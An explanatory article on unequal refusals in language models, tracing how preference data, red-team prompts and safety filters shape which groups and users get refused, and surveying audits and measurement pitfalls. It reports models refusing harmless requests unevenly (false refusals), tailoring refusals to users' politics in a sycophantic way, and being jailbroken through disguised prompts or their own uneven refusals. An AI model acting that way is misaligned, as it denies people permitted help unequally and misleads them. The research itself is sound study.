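# Unequal refusals in language models and their origins in preference data, red-team prompts and safety filters

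## How a model learns to refuse, and what makes refusals unequal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes refuse a request, meaning they decline to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that their policies rule out, such as requests for hate speech, and many also run separate filters that block text entering or leaving the model. Refusals are unequal when they depend on a social group. A model may refuse a request about one nationality but carry out the same request about another, or it may refuse one user but help another who asks for the same thing.

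Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent a model two requests for stereotypes that differed only in the nationality named. The model refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but answered the other request with "Here are some common stereotypes about French people". Prompts that are identical except for the group named or the identity of the user are called matched prompts, and the difference in refusal rate between two groups on such prompts is called the refusal gap.

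Khorramrouz and Levy studied the models' outputs and did not investigate causes. A cause could lie in any of several training stages, since most of them have some effect on what a model will refuse.

### From raw text to refusals

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete case, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens before its training as a chatbot began. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave this base model the harmful requests in a test set named SORRY-Bench, and 39.0% of its answers were unsafe.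 These were missed refusals, in which the model complied with requests it should have refused. The other 61% were not necessarily refusals, since a base model often just continues the text or misses the point.

Developers filter pretraining text, some with a keyword filter, which drops documents containing listed words, and some with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Either can treat groups differently well before the model refuses anything. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite work by Deas and colleagues, who found that automated filters remove AAL disproportionately and that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. These findings describe training text and don't show whether refusals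 change as a result, which is harder to establish.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals. Many of these are red-team prompts, which people or other models write to provoke harmful output. Ettinger and colleagues list 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers. Only about 90,000 of them, or 4%, come from safety datasets. After this stage, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 8.9%, down from 39.0%. In the sister model Olmo 3 Instruct, which has its own data mix, the rate dropped to 3.0%. DeepSeek R1, another developer's model, wrote the answers to Think's safety prompts, so any unevenness in R1's refusals could have passed to Olmo.

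Safety datasets need harmless prompts too. WildJailbreak, one of the datasets in the Olmo mix, holds more than 262,000 prompt-response pairs, and according to *AprielGuard* (2025) it includes some harmless prompts to limit false refusal. A false refusal (also called over-refusal) is the refusal of a request that the developer's own policy would allow. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag turn a prompt into a template by removing its harmful terms, then fill the gaps with either harmful or harmless ones, so that the two versions share nearly all their wording. Without such pairs, a model has little evidence to distinguish the harmful part of a prompt from the words around it. A group's name can then become a refusal trigger, which is harmless wording that the model has learned to link with refusing.

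After SFT, many developers train on preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. When one answer refuses and the other complies, the rater is in effect deciding whether the model should refuse. The rater can be a person or another model. For OLMo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o scored candidate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not for harm, and the answer with the best average became the preferred one. Other developers decide in advance which kind of answer will be preferred. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the preferred answer to a safety prompt is a refusal, which the developers obtain by instructing the model to refuse, so they only have to judge which prompts to include.

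### How a difference in ratings becomes a difference in refusals

A reward model turns preferences into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a refusal scores 1.2 and a compliant answer to the same prompt scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, so raters should pick the refusal 73 times in 100. Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, so 73 votes in 100 give a difference of about 1.0. If raters saw the same prompt with another group's name in it and picked the refusal only 62 times in 100, the difference would be about 0.5.

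In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to its starting point. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this result. If all refusals of a prompt earn one score and all compliant answers another, the odds of refusing are multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the refusal score minus the compliant score.

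To continue the invented example, suppose the model refused both versions of the prompt 20% of the time after SFT (odds of 1 to 4), and β is 0.5. For the first group, the odds grow by a factor of e^2, about 7.4, and the refusal rate rises to 65%. For the second, they grow by a factor of e^1, about 2.7, and the rate rises to 40%. An 11-point difference among raters becomes a 25-point refusal gap. With β at 1, the gap would be 11 points (40% against 29%), and with β at 0.1, both rates would exceed 97% and the gap would nearly close. Real training stops short of this optimum, so these numbers are at most a rough guide. Still, the raters' disagreement alone doesn't determine the size of the refusal gap. Even if the scores are equal, a gap remains if SFT left the two groups at different starting rates.

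Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when DPO began.

In Olmo 3, the preference stage (DPO) did not add to the safety that SFT had produced. Latif and colleagues measured a higher unsafe rate after DPO than after SFT in both Think and Instruct, and the final Instruct model, after reinforcement learning, had an unsafe rate of 3.9%. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that DPO on Dolci, the Olmo preference data, left a model more open to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) than SFT alone. On Ettinger and colleagues' safety score, where higher is better, the 7-billion-parameter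 Instruct model barely changed after DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, then fell to 87.6 after reinforcement learning. The results therefore differ on which later stage made the model less safe. They show that Olmo learned to avoid unsafe answers mostly during SFT, but none is broken down by group, so they don't show where a refusal gap would come from.

Reinforcement learning can also target safety directly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on harmful prompts only, with the refusal rate tracked as a separate measure. This separate measure is useful because a model that refuses everything does perfectly well on harmful prompts. Latif and colleagues designed a reward that also covers harmless prompts and gives zero points for refusing them.

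The last stage is the filters around the finished model. A safety classifier or keyword filter can block a message before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and from outside a block may look just like a refusal. Google lets customers adjust Gemini's filters. Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the filters off and then set to block text with a high probability of harm. The mix of refusals and compliant answers did not change significantly, so the adjustable filter does not explain the refusals, at least for that model.

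### Target group, user group and language variety

The prompts in a matched pair may differ in the target group, which the request is about, or in the user group, to which the person asking belongs or appears to belong. They may also name no group and differ only in language variety. The studies below all counted refusals directly, and they give little reason to expect one kind of inequality to predict another.

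In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to complete neutral sentences about various groups, such as "A ... is known for". It refused 169 of the 4,900 English prompts (3.4%), but 17.8% of those about a "Black person". It refused none of the Swahili translations, so the gap between groups appeared only in English.

Haq and Saldías found that Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the prompt introduced the user as a Black man than when it introduced a white man. Nearly all of that difference went away when they left out the introduction and worded the instruction in African American Language (AAL). They wrote the AAL wording themselves with the help of a language model, so the result concerns dialect markers more than natural speech. It also does not hold everywhere. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect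 Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.46% of AAL prompts and 2.85% of standard American English ones, even after fine-tuning meant to make it fairer.

Refusal rates also differ between languages. *PowerBench* (2026), which uses the language of a request as a proxy for the user's identity, compares each model's most and least refused languages. The odds ratio between them was 1.5 to 2 times the ratio expected by chance, though the biases cancelled out on average.

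### When a refusal protects and when it costs

Whether a refusal gap helps or harms a group depends on the requests being refused. More refusals give a group more protection when the requests are hateful, as in the example of the Mexican and French stereotypes, but less service when the requests are harmless. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) quote a message whose writer is proud to be Jewish, which Llama 3 8B refused as potentially discriminatory. They measured false and missed refusals separately in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.03), so a model's record on harmless requests does not predict its record on harmful ones.

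Some requests contain hateful text but are harmless. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts to remove the hate but keep the meaning. Refusing this task protects nobody and leaves the hateful post unchanged.

A refusal can disadvantage someone other than the user. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models to judge how far to trust a person's report of the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, and varied only the description of that person. Where the gap was widest, models declined to assess a reporter described as Black in 46% of sessions and one described as white in 9%. Declining meant setting the report's reliability at one half, which amounts to ignoring the report. When the models did make an assessment,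 they trusted the Black reporter slightly more, so an audit of only the answered cases would have missed the problem.

### Measuring the difference

A matched comparison yields both a refusal gap, in percentage points, and a ratio of the two refusal rates. The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions, as these invented figures show.

| Requests | Refused, group A | Refused, group B | Refusal gap | Ratio of refusal rates | Ratio of compliance rates |
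|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 12 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 8 points | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| Hateful | 92 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 8 points | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The refusal rates for the two groups differ by 8 percentage points in both rows. The model refuses harmless requests three times as often for group A as for group B. For hateful requests, the refusal rates look almost equal, but the model writes twice as many hateful texts about group B as about group A (16 against 8).

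When prompts are not matched, researchers often use a bias ratio, which is a group's share of refusals divided by its share of inputs. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 posts, and 100 of the posts are about nationality, including 8 of those refused. Nationality then accounts for 16% of refusals and 10% of inputs, so its ratio is 1.6. This equals its refusal rate (8%) divided by the overall rate (5%). Im and colleagues report average ratios of 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. However, they used real posts, and posts about nationality may differ from posts about gender in more than the group they attack.

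Refusal rates can differ between groups simply because more of the prompts about one group are hateful. If a model refuses 90% of hateful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whatever the group, and 80 of 100 prompts about group A are hateful but only 20 of 100 about group B, its refusal rates will be 74% and 26%. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by computing each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. With an even mix, both groups in the example would have a rate of 50%. In their data, the correction changed rates by at most about 2 percentage points.

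Someone also has to decide which requests are harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts check the labels on their automatically generated prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so a fair number of apparent false refusals may be defensible.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In a partial refusal, the model complies but adds warnings or objections. Im and colleagues count these as refusals, while Khorramrouz and Levy count them separately and acknowledge that their automatic labels are far less reliable for partial refusals than for full ones. The definition can even change which group appears to be treated worse. Haq and Saldías counted evasive replies, such as a request to see the full prompt, along with outright refusals. Of these 1,743 responses, only 38 were outright refusals. The Black profile received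 the most evasive replies (630), but the white profile received the most outright refusals (15 of the 38).

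## Refusals that depend on which group a request is about

Three large audits have measured how much refusals vary with the target group. Khorramrouz and Levy gave models hateful requests, and so did Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Is Not Universal*. The third team, Im and colleagues, was the only one to measure false refusals, which it did by giving models the harmless task of removing the hate from a post. All three teams examined the models' answers, but none traced the differences between groups to a stage of training.

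### Hateful requests that differ only in the group

Khorramrouz and Levy (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) used the most closely matched prompts. They turned 800 hateful prompts from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic safety dataset, into templates and filled each one with 41 groups in turn, which made 32,800 prompts. They gave all of these to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

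| Attribute | Most refused | Least refused | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality (21 groups) | Mexican | American, Canadian, French | Also high: Chinese and Iranian in GPT-4o; Ethiopian and Congolese in Llama; Ethiopian, Turkish and Indian in Gemini |
| Religion (10) | Jewish, Muslim | Taoist, then atheist and Christian | Same pattern in all models |
| Gender (5) | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women | No significant difference in GPT-4o |
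| Sexual orientation (5) | Varies | Heterosexual | Each model had a different most protected group |

Cramér's V, calculated here by dividing each chi-square value by twice the number of responses and taking the square root, roughly measures how large these differences are. It is 0 if all groups get the same mix of responses and 1 if the group alone determines the response. For Llama, V is about 0.33 for gender, 0.28 for religion, 0.23 for nationality and 0.21 for sexual orientation. GPT-4o's values are all lower, at about 0.04, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.12 respectively. Llama also complied about twice as often as the other models. GPT-4o's lower values may partly reflect how often it refuses, since a model that refuses nearly every hateful request can show only a small gap between groups.

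Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant difference between genders in GPT-4o, their only null result. They report p = 0.087 in the main text and p = 0.209 in the appendix. Only the second fits their chi-square value, but neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test does not account for every group having received the same templates. Comparing the groups template by template could detect smaller differences, so GPT-4o may still treat genders slightly differently.

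Khorramrouz and Levy also filled 400 of the templates with 24 mixed identities. Combining two often-refused groups, as in "Mexican transgender men", typically produced a refusal rate between the rates for the two groups, so the effects were not additive. Adding a transgender identity to a rarely refused nationality or religion often raised the rate well above that for the nationality or religion alone. In GPT-4o, some of these combinations had higher rates than transgender people in general. Overall, the rates for identities that mixed an often-refused group with a rarely refused one differed significantly from the rarely refused group's rate, but not from the often-refused group's.

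A high refusal rate did not reliably protect a group. When Khorramrouz and Levy used Llama's uneven refusals to attack it indirectly, Llama wrote hateful text about groups it had previously protected in about 89% of 500 manually checked attempts. The two annotators often disagreed about which attempts had failed (their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.31), but even the stricter one counted 85% as successful.

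These templates name only the target. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that also name a speaker. Kim and colleagues asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the two groups, using 80 templates and 33 identities. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 67.5 percentage points more often when a wealthy person was joking about a poor person than when a poor person was joking about a wealthy one. GPT-4o's refusal rates differed by 43.8 points between white people joking about Black people and the reverse. Grok 4, which Kim and colleagues included as a less censored model, had a gap of only 3.8 points for wealth but 25 points for race. These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so a typical pair would differ less.

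The speaker's identity can also lower the refusal rate. When the joke came from a blind person or a janitor, the rate was about 15 points lower than when the prompt gave no speaker. The refusal rate for a target group therefore depends on who else appears in the request, which limits how far results from templates that name only a target apply to other requests.

### Disguised requests, model size and language

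Brito and colleagues tested whether models still protect groups when hateful requests are disguised to get past safeguards. Their test set, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 of these adversarial prompts. It covers 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, 16 distinct groups in all, with about 2,000 prompts for each group in each language. They ran every prompt on 14 models: four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

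The main measure is the defence rate, the share of answers that a panel of three judge models labelled safe. A safe answer could be a refusal, a change of subject or generic safety advice, so the defence rate can be somewhat higher than the refusal rate. Answers not labelled safe are missed refusals.

Within a single model, defence rates differed between groups by up to 42 percentage points. In the largest models, the rate for Black people was at least 15 points above the model's average, and the rate for people with physical disabilities was 7 to 20 points below it. Smaller deviations are less certain. For 31% of the English combinations of model and group, the 95% confidence interval for the deviation includes zero.

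Defence rates varied more across groups in larger models. Brito and colleagues measure this disparity as the standard deviation of defence rates across groups. Between the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the average defence rate rose from 2% to 16% and disparity rose from 0.004 to 0.062. The larger model defended against 31% of the prompts about Black people, but 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. In Gemma 3, disparity rose from 0.025 at 1 billion parameters to 0.095 at 27 billion.

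Brito and colleagues conclude that scaling magnifies bias, but part of the increase is a floor effect. A model that resists only 2% of attacks cannot have large gaps between groups. Even if the true rate were exactly 2% for every group, chance alone would produce a disparity of about 0.003 with 2,000 prompts per group, close to the 0.004 they measured. The smallest Qwen model treats groups similarly mainly because it complies with nearly everything. But disparity also grew relative to the average defence rate, from about a fifth of it to about two fifths, so the floor effect probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

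Llama 3.2 1B is an exception, a small model that refused fairly often and fairly evenly. It defended against 36% of the prompts, more than Qwen3 32B (16%), Gemma 3 27B (24%) and GPT-4o mini (28%), yet its disparity was 0.059, about a sixth of its average defence rate. Further training on refusals improved its defence even for a group that was missing from the training data. The four Llama models also differ in more than size, since they come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) and may have had different safety training.

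Seven groups appear in both the English and Portuguese results. This table shows how many percentage points each group's defence rate is above or below the average for that language.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
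| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The order is similar in the two languages (rank correlation 0.86), but most of the differences are much smaller in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suspect that models learned sharper distinctions between groups from English training data. But the comparison is rough, because the Portuguese prompts started from a different collection of hateful texts and the Portuguese average covers a different set of groups.

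Other gaps do not carry over from one language to another. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's refusals to complete neutral English sentences, and these refusals disappeared in Swahili. The contrast with MiJaBench could be due to the language, since Swahili has far less training text than English, or to the task, which was harmless.

### Harmless requests

Im and colleagues asked their nine models to rewrite about 47,000 offensive or hateful English posts from three datasets. A model's refusal rate depended heavily on the dataset. Mixtral 8×7B refused to rewrite 3.7% of the posts in ParaDetox but 32.5% of those in HateXplain, whose posts mention social groups much more often. On the Davidson dataset, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral.

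The average bias ratio was highest for nationality (1.63), followed by religion (1.49) and political ideologies (1.36), and lowest for gender and sex (0.81). At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of all posts would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex.

Nationality (1.22 to 1.94), religion (1.15 to 1.81) and gender (0.73 to 0.90) each had an effect in the same direction in all nine models. The models come from several developers, so an accident of one training run is unlikely to explain this. A feature of the posts still could, because all nine models were given the same ones. The effect of sexual orientation was less consistent, ranging from 0.70 in Mixtral to 1.43 in GPT-4o mini.

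The pattern changed when Im and colleagues tested five of the smaller models in other languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. They later used this difference to reduce false refusals through translation. Political ideologies had high ratios in most of the languages, but race and ethnicity had the highest ratio in German, and the ratio for nationality was comparatively low in French. Each language had its own dataset, so it is hard to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the posts.

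Models can also refuse hate-free text about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas used ToxiGen, a large set of machine-generated statements about 13 groups, about half of them harmless. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the neutral English sentences about a "Black person", 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of its 169 refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none of the same prompts. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these audits, none of which covers a model released in 2026.

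Gaps also occur when a picture shows the group and the prompt doesn't name it. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, refused to answer questions about people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Most of Qwen2-VL's refusals were statements that one should not judge people by appearance. That may be a reasonable policy, but the model applied it unevenly. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so they couldn't have large gaps. Large gaps on harmless requests are therefore common but far from universal.

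### Where the audits disagree

Audits differ on how well models protect Chinese people. Brito and colleagues found that models protected Mexican people well and Chinese people poorly, which they interpret as evidence that models memorise which groups to protect rather than learning to recognise xenophobia in general. Khorramrouz and Levy also found Mexicans among the most protected nationalities, but in GPT-4o Chinese people were too. Kim and colleagues also found strong protection for Chinese people. Averaged over four models, the refusal rate was 71% for jokes by an American about a Chinese person and 41% for jokes by a Chinese person about an American.

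Differences in the prompts may explain the disagreement. Khorramrouz and Levy, like Kim and colleagues, used the same wording for every group. Brito and colleagues started from hateful texts written about each group separately, so the texts about Chinese people may have been milder or more indirect, and so harder to recognise as hateful. Al Hasan and Biswas also used ToxiGen, the source of Brito and colleagues' English texts, and found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with hateful prompts about Chinese people more often (0.17%) than with those about Mexicans (0.05%).

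That could be because of the ToxiGen texts, or because Llama really does protect Chinese people less. Khorramrouz and Levy found Chinese people near the top only in GPT-4o, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between models. Swapping the group names in the MiJaBench prompts and running them again would help separate the two explanations.

Disability is a similar case. Models protected disabled people least in MiJaBench, but when Kim and colleagues made direct requests, four of the five models refused jokes by an able-bodied person about a physically disabled one 48 to 64 points more often than the reverse. Models may refuse an open attack on disabled people but fail to refuse a disguised one.

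Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less, but their results support this only for some models. Airavata, a model developed for India, complied with 9.0% of the hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, its highest rate for any group, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 0.05% of the same prompts, its lowest rate for any group.

Khorramrouz and Levy found the highest refusal rates for transgender people and the lowest for men and women. Im and colleagues report a low refusal rate for gender and sex combined. These results do not necessarily conflict. If most of the posts in the combined category attack women, its overall refusal rate could be low even if the rate for posts about transgender people is high.

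Evidence is mixed on whether the best-protected groups also have the most false refusals, as they should if a model reacts to a group's name and so refuses both hateful and harmless requests about it. Black people have high defence rates in MiJaBench and the highest rate of false refusals in GPT-5.2, although those results come from different models. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data on Llama 3.1 8B, Jewish people had the highest rate of false refusals (16.3%) but also almost the highest rate of missed refusals (0.19%, just behind women at 0.20%). Missed refusals this rare are a weak basis for ranking groups, especially as a second judge model put their overall rate at 1.12%, compared with 0.11% from the first.

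### How the methods affect the numbers

The three main audits differ in almost every choice that could affect a refusal gap.

| | Khorramrouz and Levy | Brito and colleagues | Im and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Hateful | Hateful and disguised | Harmless, with hateful text in it |
| Same wording for every group | Yes | No | No |
| Complying with a warning counts as | Partial refusal | Missed refusal | Refusal |
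| Judge | Keyword list, then each model on its own answers | Majority of three models | One model, Phi-4 |
| Results for | Single groups | Single groups | Broad categories |

Khorramrouz and Levy favoured short, generic prompts because longer ones often contained details specific to one group. This leaves out hate speech built on a particular history or stereotype. Even with identical wording, requests can do unequal harm, since the same insult may repeat a familiar slander about one group and sound absurd about another. They did not measure how severe the harm was, so some of the gap in refusals could reflect real differences in harm. They also ran each prompt only once, with settings that allow random variation, though 800 templates per group should average out much of the noise.

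In MiJaBench, the average English defence rate also depended on how a prompt disguised the request, ranging from about 7% to 39%, while the story around the request made almost no difference. An audit that used only the most effective disguise would probably find small gaps, for the same reason that the smallest Qwen model has a small disparity.

To identify refusals, Khorramrouz and Levy used a keyword list, which they checked by hand. It classified about 72% of all responses as full refusals, and each model then labelled the rest of its own answers. Compared with human annotations, these labels had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 98% for full refusals but only around 55% for compliance and for partial refusals. Only 3.8% of the 500 responses that people checked were compliant, so the compliance score is based on about 19 answers. The comparison of full refusals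 between groups is therefore fairly reliable, but not the split of the remaining answers.

Counting refusals with a keyword list alone can miss most of a gap between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what to do in situations such as housing assistance, and varied the nationality and mental health of the person concerned. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their original filter searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but twenty of the refusals, all about North Koreans, used a curly one. Without those twenty, the ratio would have been 1.15 and the gap 8 percentage points instead of 42. The gap may have a cause other than prejudice, because sanctions could make a model more cautious about North Korea.

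Judge models avoid such failures, and they agree well with each other about refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges from different developers and found a correlation of 0.99 for false refusals, but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On the harder task of judging harmful compliance, the panel used by Brito and colleagues matched human labels in 90.5% of 2,112 cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77. Phi-4, the judge that Im and colleagues used, reached 0.74 against a human consensus, while two people reached 0.88 with each other. None of these checks compares the judges' errors across groups. If a judge is more likely to label an answer harmful when it is about one group than when the same answer is about another, it could create or hide a gap between groups.

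Differences in toxicity are the main reason to doubt the bias ratios. Im and colleagues found that models mostly refused posts that were more toxic than average, but did not adjust the ratios for toxicity. If posts about nationality are more toxic than posts about gender, some of the difference between 1.63 and 0.81 would appear even in a model that ignored the target. Al Hasan and Biswas's adjustment for toxicity changed refusal rates by at most about 2 points, but this is weak evidence that the bias ratios would also change little. Every group in ToxiGen seems to have a similar mix of hateful and harmless statements, so there was little to correct, and their method distinguishes only those two levels.

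Some evidence suggests that toxicity does not fully explain the refusals. The HateXplain posts that models refused were less toxic than the refused posts in the other two datasets, yet HateXplain had the highest refusal rates and far more group names. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and only a test that swaps the group within each post would isolate the effect of the name.

Some bias tests miss refusal gaps because they discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers. Kashif and colleagues put 154 refusals back and ran seven common scoring tools on the full set, but none identified the gap. On one word list, answers about North Koreans had scored as 2.16 times as biased as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered that ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. This made North Koreans look better treated than before, even though the model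 refused requests about them more often.

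## Refusals that depend on who is asking

To test whether a model treats users differently, researchers usually put a short self-description from an invented user, called a persona, before a request, then change the description and keep the request the same. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) includes a persona who introduces herself as Sarah, a football fan from the Midwest, and then asks how people cheat on tests. Few people open a conversation like this, but some chatbots store facts about their users and bring them into later chats, which has a similar effect.

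Nearly all the studies below counted refusals directly. The exception is OpenAI's study of user names, whose main results concern the quality of answers.

### Refusals that follow a user's politics

Li and colleagues sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The model is now several generations old, so its refusal rates are out of date, but later studies use much the same method. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write five personas for each group. The groups were liberals and conservatives, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age ranges, and fans of every team in the National Football League (NFL). The requests were for right-leaning arguments or policies, left-leaning ones, or information that OpenAI's terms restricted. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and a change of subject counted as a refusal.

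| Request | Conservative personas | Liberal personas |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| Left-leaning | 68% refused | 40% refused |

Averaged over both kinds of request, the rates are 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, so neither side did much worse. Each had trouble getting arguments for the other side, which makes it harder for users to understand an opponent's case. Li and colleagues treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's views. The user's stated politics did not significantly affect responses to requests for restricted information.

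Li and colleagues also asked whether GPT-3.5 treated people as liberal or conservative when they had not mentioned politics. They listed each persona's refusal rate on every request (r), then correlated that list with the average list for conservative personas (r_C) and the average list for liberal ones (r_L). A group's "guardrail conservatism" is the average over its personas of

corr(r, r_C) − corr(r, r_L)

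If a persona's refusals correlate at 0.7 with those of conservatives and at 0.5 with those of liberals, its score is 0.2. The scores fit American voting patterns: they rose with age, were higher for men than for women, and, among the four ethnic groups, were highest for White personas and lowest for Black personas.

The score describes which requests the model refuses, not how many. Black and white personas scored at opposite ends of the ethnic scale, yet their overall refusal rates did not differ significantly for either kind of political request. A low or high score therefore doesn't mean a group gets worse service.

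GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency with football fans. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the more GPT-3.5's refusals to personas who supported that team resembled its refusals to conservatives. The correlation was 0.42, so fans' politics account for about 18% of the variation between teams. Los Angeles Chargers fans had the highest refusal rates for all three kinds of request, for unknown reasons. GPT-3.5 refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on restricted information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones.

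Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) got different results with newer models. In *Framing the Narrative*, they placed 2,700 user biographies before questions from national election surveys and asked models to answer on a five-point scale. Three models had large gaps between conservative and liberal users on the first attempt.

| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Politically neutral user |
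|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% refused | 21.2% refused | 33.3% refused |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% refused | 3.1% refused | 7.0% refused |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% refused | 16.2% refused | 11.9% refused |

All three models refused conservatives most, whereas GPT-3.5 had refused liberals and conservatives about equally overall. Both Llama models showed the gap on every topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservatives about as often as neutral users and refused liberals less, while Claude Haiku 5.5 refused both liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users.

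Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions on abortion. A developer may well want a model not to give opinions on abortion, but that policy should apply to every user. The survey asked for ratings, not arguments, so it can't show whether these models still refuse to argue against a user's politics.

Some models had no large gaps in refusal rates. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, and its rate varied by less than 5 percentage points across every user attribute. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B refused less than 1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also had no large gap in outright refusals (5.4% overall), but it often wrote an overview of the issue without giving a rating. After repeated attempts, it still had not given a usable rating for 47% of questions from conservative personas and 37% of those from liberal personas. Counting only explicit refusals would have missed this 10-point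 difference.

### Age, gender, race and education

Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 also refused requests for restricted information more often from women than from men, and most often from Asian-Americans among the four ethnic groups. It refused younger personas more often than older ones, but this difference was due to the oldest group, aged 55 to 64, which had the lowest refusal rate. Rates for teenagers and people aged 35 to 44 did not differ significantly. Refusals to teenagers were gentler, with fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and more changes of subject.

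These demographic results are less reliable than the political ones. Li and colleagues compared two sets of Black personas written to the same instruction, and did the same with two sets of white personas. Sets for the same group got similar treatment on political requests but differed significantly on requests for restricted information. With only five biographies for each group, some of the gap between women and men, or between Asian-Americans and others, could come from incidental details in those biographies, and the Chargers result has the same weakness.

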